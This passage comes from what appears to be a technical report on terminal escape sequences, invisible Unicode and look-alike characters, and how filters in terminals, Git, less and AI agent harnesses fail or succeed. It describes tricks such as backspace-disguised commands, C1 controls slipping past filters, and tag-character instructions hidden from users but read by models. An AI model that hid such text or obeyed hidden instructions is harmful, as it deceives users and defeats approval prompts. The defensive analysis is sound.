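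A downloaded script can use look-alike characters to disguise one function as another. Boucher and Anderson defined two functions that both appeared to be named "sayHello", one with a Latin H and one with a Cyrillic letter. The program ran the one that a reader would not expect. This worked in ten of the twelve languages they tested, and zsh gave no warning. Zsh also accepted function names containing invisible characters, which most of the compilers rejected. Boucher and Anderson suggest that an attacker could replace a function that handles passwords with a look-alike that also sends the passwords elsewhere.

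The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) specifies ways to detect look-alikes. Software converts each name into a simplified form called a skeleton, and if two different names have the same skeleton, people may confuse them. The Rust compiler compares all the names in a package this way. The method needs at least two names, so it can't identify a false web address from that address alone.

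The Unicode Consortium's standard for source code advises against marking every individual letter that resembles a Latin one, a seemingly simpler approach that GitLab and VS Code adopted in some form, because it produces too many false alarms for people who write in other scripts. Those people would turn the warnings off, although they are the most likely to type a letter from the wrong alphabet by accident.

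### What removal would break

An agent's harness could delete every direction control and invisible character from the text it handles. For a user who works only in English and never uses emoji, this would do little harm, but other users would lose meaning:

| Characters removed | Example of the damage |
|---|---|
| Direction controls | An Arabic sentence that reads "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google" can appear to read "Google is a subsidiary of YouTube" |
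| Zero-width non-joiner | The Persian word for "update" becomes the name Behrooz |
| Zero-width joiner | Letters in the Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" no longer combine correctly, and a family emoji splits into separate people |
| Tag characters | The flag of Scotland becomes a plain black flag |
| Variation selectors | Some symbols change between their plain and coloured versions |

The first two examples come from the standard for source code. In the Arabic example, removing characters that can mislead a reader creates a misleading sentence, which complicates security.

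Deleting invisible characters can also break an agent's work. Suppose a file has the Persian word for "update" in its name, and the harness removes the non-joiner before passing the file list to the model. The agent would then try to open a file that doesn't exist, or open a different one called Behrooz. The harness can't delete look-alike letters, because ordinary Russian text uses the same Cyrillic letters that could disguise an English word.

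The standard recommends that code editors offer an option to show invisible characters while preserving their effect. Microsoft's Notepad, for example, marks joiners with small symbols. Similar marks on an approval prompt would alert the user to a hidden message without changing a Persian file name that contains joiners.

Narrower rules can also separate many hidden messages from normal writing. The Scottish flag emoji uses six tag characters in a row, while all but the shortest hidden instructions need many more. Embrace The Red's scanner reports a serious problem only when it finds more than ten in a row, or more than a hundred scattered through a file. When Rehberger ran it on the skill collections of OpenClaw and OpenAI, it found mostly emoji, along with a few test cases for security scanners, and he saw no sign of hidden instructions.

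## Filters for terminal text and how they have failed

A program can make untrusted text safer for a terminal by deleting control characters, by making them visible, or by working out what they would do and drawing the result itself. These methods give different results on a harmless line containing a sequence that turns text red, the word "work", a backspace, the letter "d" and a sequence that restores the normal colour. Without a filter, the terminal moves the cursor back onto the "k", replaces it with the "d" and displays "word" in red.

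| Method | Screen shows | Colour | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | `word` | Red | No protection |
| Caret notation | `work^Hd` between two spelled-out colour codes | Normal | Clutter wherever a program uses colour |
| Replacing the escape character with "?" | `?[31mword?[0m` | Normal | Other control characters still work |
| Stripping known sequences | `word` | Normal | Anything the pattern doesn't match gets through |
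| Keeping only printable characters | `[31mworkd[0m` | Normal | Debris, and no line breaks unless the filter makes an exception |
| Allowing colour codes, caret notation for the rest | `work^Hd` | Red | Text can still match its background |
| Parsing and redrawing | `word` | Red | A complete terminal emulator, and overwritten text is lost |

### Making characters visible

Caret notation replaces each control character with a caret and the printable character whose code is 64 higher. Escape, code 27, becomes `^[`, and backspace, code 8, becomes `^H`. In the example, the user can see both the "k" and the character that would have hidden it.

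The best-known filter that makes control characters visible is `cat -v`. According to Leadbeater's write-up on dgl.cx, it came from BSD Unix and annoyed the Unix team at Bell Labs. The write-up cites a 1983 critique called *cat -v considered harmful*. The GNU version also rewrites every byte outside ASCII, which makes a Greek or Japanese file unreadable, so a harness needs a more selective filter. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger published Python and Go functions that also encode control characters in a program's output.

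Caret notation is slightly ambiguous, because a file that contains a caret and a capital H looks the same as one with a backspace. It is also easy to get wrong. *Sanitize sideband channel messages* (Schindelin, 2025) proposed using it for text that Git relays from remote servers. A reviewer, Phillip Wood, noticed that the draft mishandled the delete character. Adding 64 to that character's code, 127, gives 191, which is not a valid character by itself in UTF-8. Schindelin then adopted the usual form, `^?`.

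### Removing or replacing the escape character

Trail of Bits recommended replacing every escape character with a placeholder, which it called the simplest approach. In the example, the replacement disables the colour codes, but the backspace still works, so the "k" disappears. A carriage return would still work too.

Leadbeater considers escaping only this character a good compromise. It gives some protection against the terminal flaws he found, but not against text that misleads the reader. He demonstrated this with a short script that used only backspaces. It looked like one command when displayed with `cat` but ran a different one. Encoding backspace and carriage return too would prevent this. Kubectl's slow fix covers carriage return but not backspace.

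The pager `less`, which Git uses by default to show code changes, has the same gap because it processes backspaces. An option makes `less` display control characters, but on its own it also displays every tab, which makes it impractical for source code. Leadbeater points to a later option that exempts tabs.

### Allowing only approved characters

A filter that allows only listed characters doesn't need to anticipate every attack. Leadbeater says the safest approach is to print only characters that C's `isprint()` function accepts, though most programs also need newlines. The filtered text can be ugly. In the example, the filter removes the escape characters but leaves the rest of each colour code, and "work" and "d" run together.

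Git's developers wanted to keep colours because some servers use them to highlight error messages, so Schindelin let colour codes through by default and encoded all other ASCII control characters except tabs and newlines. He thought it "highly unlikely" that colour codes could be essential to an attack that hides crucial information. Three months later, Trail of Bits used only colour codes to hide the sentence about the package server.

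Schindelin's judgment is easier to defend when a person runs Git. Invisible text does little to mislead a person, although a server could still hide part of a real warning. When an agent runs the same command, the model also reads the invisible text, which may contain instructions for it. The stricter setting in Schindelin's patch also encodes colour codes, so it suits a harness better than the default.

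A filter that allows only printable characters doesn't stop look-alike letters, because they are printable. Extending the filter to remove invisible Unicode characters would damage emoji and text in some languages.

### C1 controls

In 2023, Leadbeater reported that kitty, WezTerm and terminals based on VTE, GNOME's terminal component, accepted C1 controls in UTF-8 text by default. These controls can begin a sequence without the escape character. Trail of Bits later based its advice on the incorrect claim that every escape sequence in modern terminals begins with that character.

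Two months after the Trail of Bits post, BASHing data 2's *Beware these characters in a terminal* (2025) tested all 32 C1 controls in the sakura terminal. Eleven changed the display, and five of those hid the characters after them, including the newline. The article reports similar behaviour in the other modern emulators tested, but not in xterm or the plain text console.

| Terminal | Does it act on C1 controls? | Evidence |
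|---|---|---|
| sakura and xfce4-terminal | Yes | BASHing data 2's tests, June 2025 |
| xterm.js 6.0.0 | Yes | Its documentation |
| kitty and WezTerm | Yes, by default | Leadbeater, 2023 |
| GNU screen | Yes, unless the user turns them off | Felker, 2015 |
| xterm and the text console | No | BASHing data 2's tests, June 2025 |

The second row matters for coding agents because VS Code's built-in terminal uses xterm.js. The xterm.js document *Supported Terminal Sequences* lists the one-character openings for CSI, OSC and DCS as supported. An agent that replaces only the escape character in its text could therefore still print a usable sequence in that terminal.

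Sakura and xfce4-terminal use VTE. In GNOME's *Remove C1 support?*, the developer who added C1 controls to VTE says he did so for one person and now thinks it was a mistake. Hardly any program uses them, since xterm deliberately ignores them in UTF-8. But because VTE accepts them, other programs need more complicated filters.

Ordinary letters in UTF-8 can contain the same byte values as the C1 controls, so a filter has to decode the bytes into characters before it removes or encodes those controls. It has to use the same encoding as the terminal to decode them correctly.

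The developer Solar Designer (2015), in *s/party/hack like it's 1999*, worried that `ps`, which lists running programs and replaces control characters with question marks, relies on the user's language settings to recognize those characters. The settings have no direct connection to the terminal, and the extra code could have bugs. Felker (2015), replying in the same thread, thought programs should still trust the settings, because a filter that assumed UTF-8 would let C1 controls through if the user had correctly chosen an older encoding. The VTE developer later raised the opposite case, in which the settings are wrong and a filter that trusts them misses a dangerous character.

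Even a correct filter can fail when two programs print to one terminal at the same time. The operating system doesn't keep each program's bytes together, so bytes from two ordinary characters can land next to each other and form a C1 control. Felker worked this out with Solar Designer and saw no reasonable way for the programs to prevent it. Someone replying on the oss-sec mailing list concluded that even running `ps` in the background appeared unsafe, although a successful attack was unlikely. A harness can avoid the problem by collecting each command's output separately and doing all the printing itself.

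Felker proposed that terminal emulators stop acting on C1 controls. Until they do, users can turn these controls off in some emulators. When they are off in GNU screen, which keeps sessions running inside another terminal, screen treats them as printable and passes them to the outer terminal. The outer terminal may act on them, so the user has to turn them off there as well.

BASHing data 2 gives a reason to display C1 controls instead of deleting them. It describes checking data files for errors and finding almost every control character in them, usually because someone had converted the text from one encoding to another incorrectly. The person checking a file needs the stray characters to work out what the original text was.

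### Incomplete lists and mismatched endings

The Windows terminal ConEmu shows the risk of blocking only characters known to be dangerous. Its developer first tried to fix the window-title echoback by blocking some control characters, but Leadbeater found that one of those still allowed could run a line. In Readline, that character is a shortcut for "accept this line and fetch the next one from the history". Cmder, a ConEmu package, included a line editor that enabled this shortcut by default.

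This second flaw received its own number, CVE-2023-39150. Allowing only printable characters in the title would have blocked the shortcut, but the older attack, which requires the user to press Enter, would still have worked. Turning off title reports prevents both attacks. Leadbeater offered ConEmu's developer a patch that did this, but the developer didn't want to remove the feature.

Pattern-based stripping has a similar weakness. OpenClaw's filter, for example, recognized colour codes and links but not cursor movements. A filter that lets some sequences through must also use the same rules as the terminal to determine where each one ends.

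With its `-R` option, the pager `less` passes colour codes and clickable links to the terminal and filters other escape sequences. A link begins with an OSC string that contains the address. According to Leadbeater's write-up, `less` recognized only the two official ways to end that string, but most terminals leave the string whenever they receive an escape character followed by any other character. After an irregular ending, `less` therefore passed on the next characters as part of the address, and the terminal acted on them.

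*CVE-2022-46663* (Leadbeater, 2023) demonstrated the flaw with a query for the terminal's version. Because `less` was still running, it received the terminal's reply as if the user had typed it. One character in the reply made `less` scroll up and another made it scroll down, which displayed the query again and started an endless loop. The flaw affected versions 566 up to 608, the latest public release at the time. When Leadbeater published it on February 7, 2023, the fix was available only as a patch because the developer had not made a security release.

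According to the title recorded in Ospire's *CVE 2022 46663*, the patch makes `less` end a link when it finds an invalid escape sequence inside. That is closer to how terminals behave. A stricter design would read the address, check it and write a new link around it, so none of the original control characters would reach the terminal.

### Parsing and redrawing

Mosh, an alternative to ordinary SSH sessions that responds faster on slow connections, uses the most thorough method in the table. It runs a terminal emulator on the server, works out what the screen should look like, and sends any changes to the user's computer. Leadbeater describes this emulator as fully isolated from the user's terminal. A sequence can affect the user's terminal only if mosh supports it and reproduces the result.

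Gemini CLI's hidden screen applies the same principle to command output. This method keeps colours and progress bars and lets text editors work normally, but it also accurately reproduces a misleading screen. In the example, the user sees "word" and cannot tell that "k" was ever there.

The extra emulator also has to process hostile text, and it can have bugs. In *Terminal escape sequences*, Zalewski (2015) expected to find plenty of memory errors in code that handles escape sequences, and cited three recent reports about GNU screen. Leadbeater found an echoback in libvterm, an emulator library included in Vim and Neovim. The echoback could return only about three of the attacker's characters, and it never received a CVE number.

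Other programs weaken the method with exceptions. Screen and tmux both redraw text for the outer terminal, but each also has a passthrough sequence that sends its contents to that terminal unchanged. Leadbeater therefore calls the apparent isolation "a false sense of security". Tmux has disabled passthrough by default since version 3.3, and leaving it disabled gives some protection. But passthrough also has legitimate uses, such as a script included with the hterm terminal that sets the clipboard from inside a screen session.

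Screen can also make C1 controls work in a terminal that ignores them. A developer explains on Launchpad, a bug tracker, that screen interprets these controls itself and then redraws the result with ordinary escape sequences. Someone who chose xterm because it ignores C1 controls loses that protection inside screen unless they turn the controls off in screen too.

Windows had a different gap in its pseudo-terminal system, which stores a command-line program's screen in memory and redraws it for the connected terminal. A program could use older programming functions to store a control character in that memory as if it were visible text. The redraw sent the character unchanged, and the terminal could act on it. Holderness's *Fix conpty rendering of control characters in the buffer* made the system convert ASCII control characters to symbols from an old DOS character set, and C1 controls to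 question marks, before sending them. Microsoft's *Releases* lists the change in a preview of Windows Terminal 1.20.

A harness with a hidden screen needs the same check. After parsing the output, it should make sure each screen position holds something printable, and generate any colour or cursor sequences itself.

### Defences in the terminal and the shell

Filters will miss things, so terminals and shells need their own defences. Leadbeater advises emulator developers to copy the VT100's parsing but leave out C1 controls. He compares strict parsing with the standard for web pages, which specifies exactly how browsers should handle invalid characters because differences between programs can create security holes. If all terminals ended a broken link in the same place, filter developers would have only one behaviour to match.

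Emulators can also block risky replies. Xterm has settings that turn off title, font and window operations. Rxvt-unicode sends some old replies, including one that contains a newline, only when the `-insecure` option is on. The emulator foot restricts what a program can store by requiring new window titles to consist of printable characters. It also has a setting that limits or blocks clipboard access.

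These restrictions break some programs that depend on the replies, but they protect the user even when the program that prints the text has no filter. They can't block ordinary cursor movement, which can be used to cover text, because full-screen programs need it.

The shell's line editor can discard unexpected replies from the terminal. Readline has a function that skips a CSI sequence, but it works only after the user binds it to the characters that open one. Leadbeater wanted similar functions for OSC and DCS strings and had an unpublished patch for them. His Zsh settings cover all three, but they prevent the shell from using Alt+P for anything else, because that key sends the same characters that open a DCS string.

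A line editor can't always recognize a reply from the terminal. If a program reads the beginning of the reply and then exits, the shell receives only the rest, which looks like typed input. The shell in BusyBox, a compact set of Unix tools, could store only a short escape sequence, and it put the rest of a longer one on the command line. Leadbeater argues that if the terminal keeps control characters out of a reply, that reply alone shouldn't be enough for a successful attack.

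Code editors face a related problem because their terminals receive messages about which command is running, and ordinary output can imitate those messages. A secret value can authenticate them:

1. The editor creates a random value and gives it to its helper script in the shell.
2. The script includes the value in its messages.
3. The editor trusts a message only if the value matches.

VS Code's documentation describes an optional value, called a nonce, in the message that reports a command line. Someone writing a hostile file can't guess the nonce. When it matches, VS Code can skip some of the confirmation it would otherwise require before running that command again. The nonce is less useful against a malicious program already running in the session, which may be able to read it. iTerm2 had no comparable check when displayed text imitated its SSH helper.

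### The dispute over who should filter

Developers have argued for years about which should make text safe, the program that prints it or the terminal that displays it. Seifried (2015), who worked at Red Hat, asked people not to use "really ancient" terminals with known flaws, and reported that most or all of Red Hat's own terminals appeared to be fine. Leadbeater's audit later weakened this argument, because he found serious flaws in terminals that developers were still maintaining.

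Solar Designer also wanted printing programs to filter, but only some of their text. A user who tells `curl` to download and print a page should expect the page unchanged, but has not asked for control characters in a file name or a server's error message. Solar Designer thought programs should block ASCII control characters, C1 controls and the delete character in text such as file names and error messages.

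A third proposal was for the operating system's terminal driver to block hostile sequences. In the discussion Felker was replying to, one participant said he had argued for this for years without success. Another objected that a terminal driver never examines the data, "as that way lies madness".

The argument resumed in 2024 after developers discovered a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool. The contributor behind it had also changed libarchive, a library that unpacks archives, so that it no longer filtered control characters from error messages. Libarchive's maintainers later reversed the change. In *escaping terminal control characters*, Solar Designer (2024) considered the contributor's change too minor for a large attack and guessed that the contributor might have been testing whether the project would accept a change that weakened security.

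In the same discussion, Matthew Fernandez doubted that every program could be expected to protect the terminal, but he also doubted that terminals could solve the problem without blocking legitimate output. Solar Designer replied that there was still no established opinion. He said that the usual Linux tools filtered the names of running programs and files, but most unpacking tools and package managers did not filter what they printed. He thought package managers should start, especially with text they print before verifying a package's signature, because the package is still untrusted at that point.

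He also wanted terminals to remove truly dangerous functions, but accepted that they must keep cursor movement. He didn't blame either side for the problems that remained. The developers of xz were adding their own filter, and in a message archived by Openwall (2024), one of them said they weren't sure how much filtering was too much or too little, especially with Unicode.

Git's developers had the same dispute over a flaw, CVE-2024-52005. When a user copies a project from a server, Git prints messages from that server, which may contain escape sequences. Schindelin, who maintains Git for Windows, reported the flaw privately in early November 2024 and supplied a fix. All but one of the reviewers decided against including the fix in Git's security release of January 14, 2025, because they thought it was too likely to disrupt servers that send control characters on purpose. Several suggested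 asking the developers of terminal emulators to deal with the problem.

Schindelin was surprised, because he didn't see how a terminal could distinguish sequences that Git meant to print from those it had relayed. He had already added the filter to Git for Windows. One reply to his public proposal on the Git mailing list suggested that users might want to trust particular servers.

Linux distributions then had to choose for themselves. AlmaLinux carries a patch, *Adds the option to sanitize sideband channel messages* (Pohořelský, 2025), that adapts the filter. The patch lets all control characters through by default, so users have to turn the protection on. Git's main developers eventually moved closer to Schindelin's position. The Git 2.55 release notes list most control sequences from remote servers as disabled by default, except for colours.

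Schindelin's argument applies even more strongly to agents. Only the harness can distinguish its own interface text from text that came from the model or a tool, so it is best placed to filter untrusted text without breaking its own display. Terminals still shouldn't insert an attacker's text into the shell's input, because users also run many programs that have no filter.

### Separate text for the model and the screen

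One cleaned copy of a command's output can't serve both the model and the user well, because the same characters pose different risks to each:

| Content | Risk at the terminal | Risk at the model |
|---|---|---|
| Escape sequence | The terminal may carry out an instruction | The model may copy it into an answer or a file |
| Backspace or carriage return | New text can cover old text | The model may report text that the user never saw |
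| Tag characters | Usually nothing appears | The model may decode and follow a hidden instruction |
| Prompt injection in plain language | None | The model may follow it |

A terminal filter can be strict about control characters because its output only has to be readable, but a model may need the exact text to work on a file. Suppose a source file contains "work", a backspace and "d", which a terminal displays as "word", and the user asks the agent to change "word" to "term". If the harness gives the model the text as displayed, the model will search the file for "word" and won't find it.

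Caret notation keeps control characters visible, but a model that rewrites a file from the encoded text may save a caret and an H where there was a backspace. The harness has to indicate that some characters are encoded, or give the model a way to read the original bytes when it needs them.

The harness also has to filter the model's answer before displaying it, because the model can produce escape characters itself. Paste filters act only on text that the user pastes, so they don't catch these characters.

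The user's copy should also have a visible mark wherever the model's copy contains hidden characters. If the harness removes tag characters from the user's copy but leaves them in the model's, the user can't tell that the model received them. For an approval prompt, the harness should build the display from the exact command it will run and make any control characters visible. If it deleted them only from the display, the user would again be approving something other than what the shell receives.
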